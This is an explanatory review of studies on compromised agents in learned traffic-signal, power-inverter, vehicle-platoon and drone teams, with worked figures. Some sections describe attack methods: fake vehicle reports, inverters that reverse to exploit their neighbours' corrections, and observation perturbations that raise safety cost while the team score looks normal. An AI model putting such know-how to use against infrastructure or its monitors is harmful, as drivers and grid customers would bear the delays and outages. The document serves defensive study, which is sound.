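Widely used adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS adjust signal timings by rules that engineers wrote. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical learned alternative. In its 5×5 grid, the agent at each junction receives the number of vehicles approaching in each incoming lane and how long the first one has waited. Every five seconds it chooses a phase, which is a set of movements that can safely have green together, such as both straight-ahead directions on the main road. Changing phase takes two seconds of yellow and all-red.

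After each choice, the junction receives the reward

$$r = -\sum_{l}\big(\text{queue}_l + 0.2\,\text{wait}_l\big),$$

where $l$ runs over its incoming lanes. If two lanes have queues of 4 and 6 cars and waits of 20 and 30 seconds, the reward is −(10 + 0.2 × 50) = −20. Without the second term, the junction could leave a single car on a side street indefinitely, because a queue of one costs so little.

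This reward covers only the junction's own lanes, so it does not reward the junction for holding cars back to relieve a neighbour. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) describes a team in the stricter sense, in which nine junctions share one policy and train on the sum of all their rewards. Each junction chooses among eight phases and also observes its neighbours' current phases and how long ago they changed.

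### How one signal jams the next

A single-lane approach might receive 600 vehicles an hour and be able to discharge 1,800 per hour of green. If it has green half the time, its capacity is 900 an hour, which is more than enough. If an insider cuts green to a quarter of the time, capacity falls to 450 and the queue grows by 150 vehicles an hour. A stationary car takes up about 7.5 metres including the gap in front of it, so a 300-metre block holds 40. The queue fills the block in 16 minutes and then blocks the junction upstream.

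| Share of time on green | Capacity per hour | Queue growth per hour | Time to fill the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | None | Never |
| 30% | 540 | 60 | 40 minutes |
| 25% | 450 | 150 | 16 minutes |
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 4 minutes |

The queue keeps growing only if the green share falls below a third, because a third of 1,800 is 600. Real queues start to build at a somewhat higher share, since cars don't arrive at an even rate. A small amount of sabotage may therefore do little damage on a quiet road but start a jam at rush hour.

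Once the block is full, the harm also reaches drivers whose routes don't pass the insider. Suppose the block's 600 cars an hour all come from one upstream lane that carries 800, and the other 200 turn off before the block. Only 450 cars an hour can now enter the block. Three out of four cars in the lane are heading there, so the lane slows to 600 an hour, and only 150 of the turning cars get through. The lane loses 200 cars an hour, compared with 150 at the insider's own stop line.

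In this example, the queue clears faster than it builds. If an engineer restores the half green just as the block fills, the queue shrinks by 300 cars an hour and clears in 8 minutes. Over the full 24 minutes, 240 cars arrive and lose an average of about two minutes. If the jam has already spread upstream, clearing it takes longer.

The queue grows in the same way if the signal is not compromised but a trusted data source falsely reports that the side street is full. The signal can check that report against another sensor, but such checks do not help if the signal itself is compromised.

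### Signals that have visibly failed

A signal that goes dark is an easier case than an insider, because everybody knows that it has failed. In *MalLight*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2024) simulated dark signals at one of 16 junctions in Hangzhou and four of 49 in Manhattan. With one rule-based controller in Manhattan, the four dark junctions let through 348 fewer vehicles in an hour, but the whole network completed 578 fewer trips. The researchers attribute the difference to queues that spilled over into junctions whose signals still worked.

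Learned signals did not always cope with the failure better than a fixed timetable. In Hangzhou, traffic through the dark junction fell by 42.8% when its neighbours used independent Q-learning, in which each junction learns separately, and by 27.5% when they used fixed timings. Vehicles still completed far more trips overall with the learned signals (4,133 against 2,653), so the larger percentage loss may reflect a higher starting level rather than a more fragile system.

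To make the neighbours help, Yang and colleagues changed their reward to

$$r_i = -P_i - \sum_{j \in M} w_j P_j.$$

Here $P_i$ is the pressure at junction $i$, the difference between the numbers of cars queueing on its incoming and outgoing lanes. $M$ is the set of dark junctions, and $w_j$ is larger for dark junctions that junction $i$ can influence more. A working signal now loses reward when cars queue at a dark junction, so it learns to hold some cars back. The loss at the dark junction in Hangzhou fell to 13%. Without the extra reward but with the rest of the method unchanged, the loss was 30.9%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the extra reward.

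In Manhattan, the method kept working until about 15 of the 49 signals had failed, after which losses rose sharply. It also required knowledge of which signals had failed and working detectors at those junctions. With a hidden insider, neither would be reliably available.

An honest neighbouring signal with no information about the insider would detect only unusual traffic, and signals can be trained for that. Pei and colleagues did this by repeatedly estimating which patterns of demand their junctions handled worst and training on those patterns more often. In a simulated part of Monaco, this cut the worst-case queue by 74% and the average queue by 75% for one of four learning algorithms, so that algorithm had probably learned a poor policy to begin with. They varied only the demand and included no insider, so whether this training helps against one is untested.

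### Finding a hidden insider among the signals

In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) made the traffic signals themselves the insiders. The simulated grids had 25 or 100 junctions, 10% to 30% of which were compromised. In two of the four attacks, the compromised signals took the wrong actions, either each staying on one phase throughout or several forcing the same phase together. In the other two, they followed their trained policy but received inverted queue lengths or noisy readings. None of these attacks occurred during training.

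The detector analyses a completed record of each signal's behaviour. It sorts traffic conditions into eight types, identifies which phase the signal chose in each, and maps how the signal moves from one combination of condition and phase to the next. A signal stuck on one phase has an unusually simple map. The detector also measures how strongly each signal relied on messages from its neighbours, then ranks the signals by how much they stand out.

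Murimi scores the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen insider ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest signal. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Compromised signals | 25 junctions | 100 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck on one phase | 0.592 | 0.905 |
| Forcing the same phase together | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| Inverted queue lengths | 0.636 | 0.571 |
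| Noisy readings | 0.488 | 0.541 |

These are averages over the three shares of compromised signals, for the version of the detector that combines both kinds of evidence. This version worked well against wrong actions in the large grid, perhaps because there were more honest signals for comparison. It was not much better than guessing in the small grid or against bad data.

Even the best results would send engineers to some junctions without an insider. With 10 stuck signals among 100, the score was 0.982, but on average only about 7.6 of the 10 most suspicious signals were insiders. The detector was also given the number of insiders, which a city would not know in advance.

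Looking for the junctions with the lowest reward did not help. That method scored exactly 0.500 against every attack, as would be expected if all the signals received the same reward. Murimi also points out that a low reward at one junction may come from congestion that began elsewhere, which is another example of the credit-assignment problem.

Murimi then tried cutting off messages from the suspected signals. The results were mixed, and in one test with noisy readings, cutting them off did statistically significant harm. A stuck signal holds back and releases the same cars whether or not its neighbours receive its messages, so there was little reason to expect a large improvement. Putting a suspected signal on a fixed timetable would address its actions directly, but Murimi did not test that.

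The study measures detection and does not report how much delay the insiders caused. The attacks also followed simple rules. An insider that trained against the detector could vary its phases enough to look normal while still giving a busy road too little green time. If it behaved like the insider in the queue example, the jam would reach the next junction in 16 minutes, and a detector that needs a long record might be too slow.

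### False reports to an honest signal

In much of the research on attacks against learned traffic signals, the attacker falsifies a signal's data without tampering with the signal itself. Many proposed systems would count cars by radio, with each vehicle reporting its own presence. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, tested how drivers could exploit this in a simulated part of Monaco with 30 signalised junctions. None of the signals was compromised, but 30 of the 493 vehicles worked together to shorten their own trips, and each could pretend to be up to ten cars.

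| What the 30 vehicles reported | Their average wait | Everyone else's average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One car each (honest) | 15.3 seconds | 25.3 seconds |
| Ten cars each, always | 2.0 seconds | 37.6 seconds |
| A number chosen by a learned, coordinated policy | 1.2 seconds | 40.9 seconds |

Qu and colleagues report that the learned policy increased other drivers' waiting time by 62.7% compared with honest reporting, although the averages in their table give 61.7%. The increase varied widely among the five groups of colluding vehicles. The standard deviation was 12.6 seconds, almost as large as the increase of 15.6 seconds, and in one group the increase was only 38%.

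In total, the 30 vehicles waited about 425 seconds less, while the other 463 waited about 7,200 seconds more, or about 17 seconds for every second saved.

Qu and colleagues suggest updating the signals' policy often, because the vehicles needed about 3,000 simulated episodes to learn their strategy, and even 1,000 could take a year or more on real roads. But vehicles that always claimed to be ten cars needed no training and raised other drivers' waits by 49%. The other main suggestion is strict certification, which would deal with both strategies by preventing one car from passing for ten.

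The same pattern appears in a simulation of a single junction in Cologne. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) attacked one learned signal, so their experiment is not direct evidence about teams. The signal receives the queue length and the first car's waiting time for each of eight lanes. The attacker controls the reports from the northern approach and can see only that approach and the signal's current phase. It can report cars that do not exist, but it cannot hide real ones or change the reports from other directions.

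The attacker first watches the signal and trains a network to imitate it. The copy predicts the signal's choice correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy that sees all four approaches. The attacker then uses the copy to work out how many cars to invent. These are the average waiting times across the network, which was 5.3 seconds without an attack:

| Attack | Up to 10 fake cars per lane | Up to 20 fake cars per lane |
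|---|---|---|
| Copy that sees one approach | 15.4 seconds | 27.2 seconds |
| Copy that sees all approaches | 16.7 seconds | 26.7 seconds |
| Always report the maximum | 17.5 seconds | 28.4 seconds |
| Report random numbers | 9.8 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

Letting the attacker see more of the junction made little difference, and always reporting the maximum did at least as much harm as using a trained copy. An attacker that can only make one queue look longer doesn't have much to learn. With ten fake cars per lane, the northern approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. The wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds there and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds in the other three directions.

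The signal in the table was one of the more vulnerable ones. Across five independently trained signals, ten fake cars per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Even the worst result for fake cars, 28.4 seconds, was below the 38.9 seconds that Saleh and colleagues measured for a fixed timetable at the same junction. Switching to that timetable in response to this attack would therefore have made the delays worse.

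The study also gives a rough idea of how much more harm a compromised signal could do. An attacker who had the signal's network weights and could raise or lower every number it received increased the average wait to 56.4 seconds. A hijacker who controlled the lights could do at least as much harm by showing the same phases, without needing to deceive the signal.

Some of these reports should be easy to catch. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, a lane can receive at most five cars in the ten seconds between decisions, so ten extra cars in one step cannot be real. Saleh and colleagues propose checking how fast queues grow but have not tested this. An attacker who knew about the check could add the cars gradually.

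### Recovering missing sensor data

A traffic signal that discards suspect data still needs readings to act on. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing readings with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy or incomplete data into realistic data in small steps. The estimates go to the signal's existing policy, which stays unchanged. A separate monitor must first flag the suspect data. Like the fake-report studies, this work concerns bad data, and it explicitly excludes attacks on the controller or the lights.

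The researchers took 3,600 seconds of morning-peak recordings from 12 detector channels at a real junction and blanked out half the channels. The model estimated the missing values from the remaining channels, the previous four seconds and the previous phase. Its estimates were much closer to the true measurements than the incomplete input was, and they improved further after some training on local data. Because the test used a recording, the estimates could not affect traffic.

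A separate test connected four roadside radars, a small computer at the junction, a server and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system delivered a decision in 99.79% of its one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. The researchers timed the recovery model separately. It and the rest of the chain together took about 38 milliseconds per cycle. The method is therefore fast enough to use, but neither test measured whether it keeps traffic moving when detectors fail.

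The evidence on traffic comes from simulation. With sensors missing, average travel times were 12.75% lower than with an earlier recovery method. But the benefit depends on the monitor that identifies the missing channels. With half the channels missing, Li and colleagues measured these average travel times:

| | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 704 seconds | 667 seconds |
| Monitor finds 60% of missing channels | 485 seconds | 585 seconds |
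| Monitor finds 80% of missing channels | 386 seconds | 536 seconds |

(The Hangzhou figures with recovery are for a model that had some training on local data.)

In the same study's main experiments, average travel time under a fixed timetable, which needs no sensors, was 428 seconds in Jinan and 496 in Hangzhou. The recovered signals beat the timetable only in Jinan, and only when the monitor found 80% of the missing channels. In Cologne, the learned signal remained better than a timetable even under attack. A city would have to compare learned signals with a timetable on its own roads before deciding when to switch between them. The monitor in the Jinan and Hangzhou tests never raised a false alarm, but real monitors do.

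### What a conflict monitor prevents

The learned policies in these experiments cannot give green to two crossing streams of traffic, because they choose only from a list of safe phases. On a real street, a hijacked controller might signal a combination that is not on the list. A separate device in the roadside cabinet, the conflict monitor, guards against this. In the North American standard NEMA TS 2, the equivalent device is called a malfunction management unit. The device reads the voltages going to the lamps and compares them with a stored table of movements that may run together. If two conflicting movements have green at once, it overrides the controller within about a second and sets the junction to flashing lights.

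The monitor is useful against an insider because it does not depend on the controller working correctly. An intruder who takes over the controller through the network cannot make the monitor allow conflicting greens, at least if changing the stored table requires physical access to the cabinet.

But the monitor does not check whether the lights suit the traffic. The signal in the queue example never shows a forbidden combination, even though it gives a busy road green only a quarter of the time. Delay is therefore the more likely harm from an insider at a properly equipped junction. An insider could also cause delay by trying to show conflicting greens, because the monitor would then set the lights flashing, which would probably reduce the junction's capacity.

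Yang and colleagues note that flashing lights leave each driver to decide when to go, and field research found that the lights do not remove the danger of collisions. In their simulation of a dark junction in Hangzhou, independent Q-learning had 36 collisions in an hour and their own method had 11. These numbers can't predict real crashes, because the researchers set the probability that a driver would ignore other cars and used the collisions to create congestion.

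Delay can also be dangerous. A fire engine can drive through a red light but may be unable to get past a line of stationary cars. If the 40-car queue cleared at 450 cars an hour, a fire engine that joined the back and could not overtake would take more than five minutes to reach the junction.

There is little direct evidence on emergency vehicles. In a simulated part of Cologne with eight junctions, Li and colleagues added random noise to the signals' readings. The average wait for emergency vehicles rose from 8 to 25 seconds with one learned controller, but fell from 6 seconds to zero with a rule-based one. These round, contradictory numbers suggest that the test included very few emergency vehicles.

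A second independent limit could reduce the delay an insider can cause. In the queue example, a device that guaranteed the approach green at least a third of the time would stop the queue from growing steadily, whatever the learned policy did. It would also make the signal less flexible, because a guarantee sized for the morning peak would give green to an empty road at night. Engineers could set different limits for different hours, but they would have to keep those limits outside the controller, where a hijacker could not change them.

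## Simulations of power grids, drones and robot hands

Experiments on traffic signals cannot show whether their findings apply to other machines. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues compared teams of trained agents in four simulators of robot hands, small drones, road traffic and power networks. They applied the same 13 kinds of disturbance in each, so the results also show whether a team that copes with one kind tends to cope with another.

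### How the 82,620 experiments fit together

The four simulators provide 18 tasks: six each for hands and drones, and three each for traffic and voltage.

| Simulator | Team members | Typical task | Steps per run | Link to the real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Two robot hands | Pass an object from one palm to the other | About 80 | Model of the Shadow Hand, a physical robot hand |
| Drones | One agent per quadrotor | Hold a formation without colliding | About 1,600 | Model of the Crazyflie, a small quadrotor |
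| Traffic | 25 signals, or a line of vehicles | Reduce waiting, or keep safe gaps | About 1,000 | Traffic simulator SUMO |
| Voltage | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters | Keep the voltage within limits | About 200 | Recorded demand and sunshine |

Each team learned with one of three algorithms. MAPPO and its relative HAPPO learn from fresh experience, and their policies become less random as training goes on. MADDPG reuses stored experience and adds random noise to the members' actions throughout training.

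The researchers also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings that a designer chooses before training, such as the size of the networks or whether members share one. Changing one setting at a time gave 34 versions. They tested each version once without a disturbance, 13 times during a disturbance to measure robustness, and 13 times after one to measure resilience. With five training runs of each version, the total is

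$$5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620.$$

The formula has no separate factor for the three algorithms. The work took about 230,000 GPU-hours, or 26 years on a single GPU.

Twelve of the 13 disturbances combine three choices: whether the disturbance affects observations or actions, whether it affects one member or all of them, and whether it is random, greedy (doing the most harm at each step) or learned (planning harm over the whole run). The thirteenth changes the environment, such as by adding obstacles or raising electricity demand. Some of these changes affect the scoring rule instead of the physics. In the voltage tasks, the upper voltage limit could fall anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3 times the normal voltage, so a poor result under this disturbance may mean that the target was impossible to meet.

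### One bad member at one-fifth strength

To disturb actions, Li and colleagues mixed a member's trained policy $\pi$ with a harmful one $\hat\pi$:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\pi + \epsilon\,\hat\pi.$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when disturbing every member and to 0.2 when disturbing only one. When they disturb actions, the single bad member therefore misbehaves in one step out of five on average. For observations, $\epsilon$ instead limits how far the false reading can be from the true one.

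This makes the disturbance of one member stronger for that member, but usually weaker for the team. The expected number of harmful actions per step depends on the team's size:

| Team | All members at 0.1 | One member at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hands | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 inverters | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 25 traffic signals | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 38 inverters | 3.8 | 0.2 |

These tests are closer to an intermittent fault than to a takeover, because a hijacked member would not return to normal behavior between harmful actions. In StarCraft, the most damaging insiders hid or drew their teammates away over many steps. If each step independently has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, the chance of ten harmful steps in a row is about one in ten million.

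One of them may be an exception. The main text gives a weight of 0.2 for every action attack on a single member, but the appendix gives a probability of 1 for the learned attack, which would be a full takeover. The published averages do not show which value the researchers used.

### When good teamwork predicts robustness

Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to perform well under mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Across the disturbances, damage correlated with the weakening of the link at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

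This result follows partly from the study measuring robustness as the return during a disturbance. Suppose three teams normally score 100, 90 and 80. A mild disturbance that lowers their scores by 1, 3 and 2 points leaves 99, 87 and 78. Losses this small could hardly have changed the order. A severe disturbance that lowers their scores by 75, 30 and 45 points leaves 25, 60 and 35, which makes the best team the worst. A designer can therefore learn little from ordinary performance about how teams will handle severe disturbances, which are the ones that matter for an insider.

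MADDPG was an exception to the general pattern for disturbed actions, largely because its teams coped well when one member misbehaved. Li and colleagues attribute this to the noise in its training. That explanation fits the StarCraft experiments, where training against random actions also helped. MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were wrong.

Robustness and resilience also do not always occur together. In one task, two drones had to fly to separate targets while receiving slightly false observations. They reached the right area but could not hold their positions, though they flew normally once the false readings stopped. In another task, the drones coped with extra obstacles, with only minor collisions. But when the researchers removed the obstacles and restarted the drones from where the disturbance had left them, close to the target, one accelerated too fast and overshot, and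 both then struggled to settle. They had started farther away in training, so they had not practised this short approach.

The second example matters for plans that rely on switching an insider off, because the honest members still have to recover from an unfamiliar position. A team can practise this in a simulator by starting some training runs from such positions.

### Whether robustness carries over

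For every pair of disturbances, Li and colleagues checked whether the teams that did well under one also did well under the other. Scores under two disturbances of the same kind, such as two attacks on actions, tended to agree. They agreed less when the two disturbances affected different things (observations, actions or the environment), or when one disturbed a single team member and the other disturbed all of them.

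The study describes the different kinds of disturbance as uncorrelated, but its tests show only that some correlations are lower than others. The evidence on one member versus all members is also weaker than it appears. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the published statistics imply 156 data points. The 12 disturbances used to compare one member with all form 66 pairs, but the statistics imply 144 data points. If the analysis counted each pair twice, the difference between one member and all might not be statistically significant.

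Earlier experiments support the same practical conclusion. Li and colleagues note that M3DDPG, which trains teams against small disturbances of every member, produced teams that failed when one member received a large disturbance. They also note that teams trained with the belief method from the StarCraft experiments, in which members estimate who is an insider, remained vulnerable to false observations. WALL succeeded against unfamiliar attacks in StarCraft, but those attacks all changed actions, so its success doesn't contradict this conclusion.

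A power company that wants protection against a hijacked inverter therefore has to test that case, even if its system performs well when all the sensors are noisy.

### When members should share a network

Parameter sharing lowered performance on average, both with and without disturbances. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Members with different jobs need different policies; the inverters in a power network, for example, sit at different points and affect the voltage differently. A shared policy may also depend too much on every member behaving alike.

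The effect was not the same everywhere. Sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where members have similar observations and goals. The researchers also tried MAPPO with and without sharing on older benchmarks, including StarCraft and simulated animals whose joints are separate agents:

| Task | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three marines | 18.6 | 11.6 |
| StarCraft, two Stalkers and three Zealots | 28.7 | 25.2 |
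| Simulated ant | 12,256 | 17,261 |
| Simulated cheetah | 19,273 | 28,280 |

Giving each agent its own network cut the score of the three StarCraft marines by 38% but raised the ant's by 41%. A designer who shares one network among agents because it worked in StarCraft could therefore weaken a team made up of different kinds of machines.

These results do not show how much danger comes from all members sharing one flaw, because a team that performs worse to begin with will usually also score lower during a disturbance, whether or not its members fail together. Showing a shared flaw would require comparing teams that perform equally well under ordinary conditions and counting how many members make the same mistake.

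### What tuning can buy

The researchers then chose the best combination of settings for each task. On average, this improved cooperation by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%, without any special defence against insiders. When they applied the same settings to ERNIE, one of the defences in the StarCraft comparison, its robustness rose by 65.83% and its resilience by 82.96%.

A team can have a higher robustness score and still lose more points to a disturbance. Suppose a team scores 100 normally and 70 during a disturbance. Raising these scores by the average improvements gives about 153 and 94. Both scores are higher, but the team now loses about 58 points instead of 30 and keeps about 62% of its normal score instead of 70%.

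The improvements are probably overstated because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they report. Choosing the settings on some disturbances and testing them on others would give a fairer estimate and show whether the tuning carries over to new ones.

Early stopping is the setting most directly connected with insiders. The researchers kept the version of a team with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, instead of the final version. Together with other changes, this raised robustness by 13.62% and cooperation by 2.85% on average. The method cannot lower the combined score on the tests used for selection, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Still, the precaution takes little extra work for anyone who already has a simulator and a set of attacks.

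### How a solar inverter controls voltage

Electricity networks were built to carry power from large plants to homes, but homes with rooftop solar panels also send power back. This raises the local voltage, while heavy demand lowers it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simulator that Li and colleagues used for their voltage tasks. In it, each agent controls an inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid.

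The simulator's safe voltage range is 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, meaning 95% to 105% of the normal voltage. An inverter can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power, or lower it by absorbing reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work.

Every three minutes, the agent receives measurements from its region: the voltages, the demand, the solar output and the reactive power from the previous step. It then picks a number $a$, which sets the reactive power:

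$$q = a\sqrt{s_{\max}^2 - p^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the inverter's solar output and $s_{\max}$ is its total capacity. The inverter supplies reactive power when $a$ is positive and absorbs it when $a$ is negative. In the smallest network, $a$ can range from −0.8 to 0.8. An inverter with 10 kilowatts of panels and a capacity of 12 can supply or absorb up to 5.3 units of reactive power in full sun. At night it can supply or absorb up to 9.6, because solar power takes up none of its capacity. An insider in that inverter would have the same limits.

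The team reward penalises voltages away from 1 and, to a lesser extent, the use of reactive power. Each inverter affects the voltage throughout the network, though less with distance, so the agents must compensate for one another. Suppose solar exports would raise the voltage on a street to 1.08, and each of three inverters can raise or lower it by 0.02. The two honest inverters absorb as much reactive power as they can.

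| What the third inverter does | Voltage on the street |
|---|---|
| Absorbs reactive power with the others | 1.02 |
| Disconnects its reactive power | 1.04 |
| Supplies reactive power | 1.06 |

The two honest agents can make up for a missing partner but not for a hostile one, because a hostile partner stops helping and also undoes part of their work.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison on the smallest network, learned control kept the voltage within limits on a typical summer day and a typical winter day. It wasted less power than droop control, a simple rule by which each inverter responds to its own voltage, but more than a central calculation with full knowledge of the network. But in the largest network, the learned agents pushed in the wrong direction on the winter day. The researchers conclude that learning did not significantly outperform droop control, so a utility would need another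 reason to accept the added risk.

### Turning the neighbours' help against the grid

An insider can do more damage by exploiting its neighbours' corrections than by pushing steadily in one direction. According to Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, Ju and Lin had shown that such an attacker can do nearly twice the damage its own reactive power would allow. A simple example, with one unit of reactive power on each side, shows how:

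| Moment | Insider | Neighbours | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours have corrected for the insider | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Insider suddenly reverses | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Neighbours have corrected again | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Insider reverses again | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Veith and colleagues tested this attack in a simulated medium-voltage grid. The attacker controlled inverters at three points, and those at six others followed a fixed rule that adjusted reactive power in small steps. When the researchers added recorded weather and changing demand, the voltage exceeded 1.25 in July. The calculation failed after two or three oscillations.

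They then replaced the scripted attack with a reinforcement-learning agent that observed only its own part of the grid. The agent was rewarded for abnormal voltages and had no instruction to alternate direction, but it found the same attack and reversed direction more quickly than the scripted version.

The experiment exaggerates the danger. The researchers made the solar plants unusually large so that the effect would appear quickly, and they left out the grid's inertia and the rules that limit rapid voltage changes. They say an operator enforcing those rules would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation. The honest inverters also followed a fixed rule, so the experiment is not direct evidence about a learned team. A learned team might still be vulnerable, because Wang and colleagues' agents often behaved much like droop control.

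Uncompromised inverters can also help stop an oscillation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020) describes a learned controller that changes how these inverters respond to voltage. In a simulated morning attack with 20% of the inverters compromised, the controller stopped the oscillation almost immediately. The inverters had plenty of spare capacity for reactive power at that hour, but they would have less at noon, according to the capacity formula.

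Later papers study other defences. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a single agent against the most harmful disturbances they could compute, and the agent kept the simulated voltage stable. *DynaTrust-VVC* (2026) proposes trust-based detection for voltage control with several agents.

### Before the protection acts

Protective settings in the inverters limit how far an insider can push the voltage. Under the default settings of the North American standard IEEE 1547-2018, an inverter must disconnect within 0.16 seconds if the voltage exceeds 1.2. Above 1.1, it must disconnect within 2 or 13 seconds, depending on its type. Veith and colleagues' attack reached 1.25, so under these settings the honest inverters would have disconnected almost at once.

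Disconnecting inverters when the voltage is too high protects equipment but also gives an insider another way to cause harm. If the insider briefly pushes the voltage high enough, its honest neighbours will disconnect and the grid will lose their solar power. An attacker with full control of an inverter might also stop that inverter from disconnecting, although the neighbours' settings and the utility's separate equipment would still work.

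In the three-inverter example, the hostile inverter raises the voltage to 1.06, which is outside the safe range but below the level at which inverters must disconnect, so the problem could continue for hours. Many inverters reduce their solar output as the voltage rises. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022) describes this response as a curve that converts measured voltage into a limit on power. The honest owners would lose part of their output even though no inverter had disconnected. A simulator that advances in three-minute steps can show this slow loss, but not the order in which inverters disconnect within a few seconds.

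One faulty inverter is mainly a local problem, because disrupting a whole power system would take many. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, 2025) found that attacks had a significant effect only when carefully planned, but that compromising a relatively small share of Australia's rooftop and other distributed solar power could be enough. A single software update that compromised thousands of inverters could therefore cause a national problem.

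### Harm that the team score hides

The voltage reward averages over every point in the network. The largest network has 322 points, so an insider that pushes one street's voltage out of range changes only one of 322 terms. Its neighbours' corrections might improve some of the others. An operator who monitored only the team's score could miss the problem.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack to exploit this kind of gap. They studied teams that maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker makes small changes to the observations of a few randomly chosen team members. In several simulated tasks, the attack raised the safety cost more than earlier attacks did, while the reward stayed close to normal.

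The attack plans for the honest members' corrections. If $Q_c$ estimates the future safety cost in state $s$, the attacker looks for actions $a_M$ by the compromised members that solve

$$\max_{a_M}\;\min_{v}\; Q_c(s,\, a_M,\, a_U + v),$$

where $a_U$ is what the honest members would normally do and $v$ is a limited correction. Suppose one harmful action adds 5 to the safety cost, but the honest members can remove 4 of it. Another adds only 3, but they can remove only 1. The attacker chooses the second action because it leaves a cost of 2 instead of 1. It then alters the compromised members' observations to bring their actions as close as possible to the chosen ones.

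Zhu and colleagues also prove that the extra safety cost cannot grow faster than the square of the number of compromised members. This is an upper limit, so doubling the number of insiders will not necessarily quadruple the harm. The attacker needs a view of the whole system and detailed knowledge of the team's algorithms, so the attack is more useful for testing designs than for predicting a typical intrusion.

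### Buildings that shift their demand

Power companies can also balance the grid by changing when customers use electricity, known as demand response. When agents learn to do this, each one controls a building and might charge a battery when power is plentiful and use it when demand is high. An insider could do the reverse, or mislead its neighbours about what it is doing.

The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) reports an experiment in which one building was a malicious agent. The agents relied on one another's observations, and the malicious one learned to alter its own so that the others made bad decisions. Ramping, which measures how sharply total demand changes from one moment to the next, rose by 41.43%.

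That is a clear example of one member misleading a team, but it does not show that such an attack could cause a blackout. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) notes that ramping is unlikely to affect grid stability unless it comes with high consumption or large peaks. A serious attack would need many buildings or a very large customer, such as an industrial park.

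Some simulated teams are much larger. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads* (2023) tested learned control of air conditioners in 10 to 1,000 houses, including cases with faulty communication. These faults were not attacks, so the tests do not show whether one house sending deliberately false messages could mislead as many neighbours in a group of 1,000 as in a group of ten.

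### Vehicles in a line

Two of Li and colleagues' traffic tasks use a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate their speeds so that they can travel close together. In the first task, vehicles close a gap to the leader, and in the second, they slow down behind it. Each vehicle controls its speed using the movement of the vehicle in front and messages from its neighbours.

An insider near the front of a line of vehicles can force everyone behind it to brake, while one at the back can disturb few others. Suppose an insider and the vehicle behind it are travelling at 30 metres per second, 35 metres apart, and the follower starts braking one second after the insider. If both brake equally hard, the follower travels 30 metres farther before stopping, leaving 5 metres between them.

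The simulator limits braking to 2 or 3 metres per second squared. A real car can brake at about 8 on a dry road, and an attacker controlling one has no reason to brake gently. The hijacked car would stop in 56 metres. A follower still limited to 3 would need 180 metres, including the delay, but would have only 91 before hitting the insider. An insider trained within the simulator's limits could never learn this attack. A real follower could also brake harder in an emergency, so a useful test would have to include both the insider's full braking power and the safety system that responds to it.

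### Drones that check one another's messages

Drones flying in formation also depend on knowing where their neighbours are. In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, Rudzītis and Chiumento added a filter to three simulated drones that had already learned to fly in a V shape. The filter did not require retraining the policy or examples of attacks.

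The researchers first recorded 100 normal flights, which gave about 60,000 examples. For each incoming message, the filter calculates features such as how far a drone's reported position has changed and whether that change fits its speed. It rejects messages that differ too much from the normal examples and fills in the missing information by averaging recent observations or extending their trend.

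They scored detection with F1, which combines the share of bad messages the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Information used by the filter | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Changes over time, motion, comparison with other drones, and formation | 0.999 |
| Changes over time only | 0.997 |
| Formation only | 0.549 |
| All of the above, plus general signs of anomalies | 0.699 |

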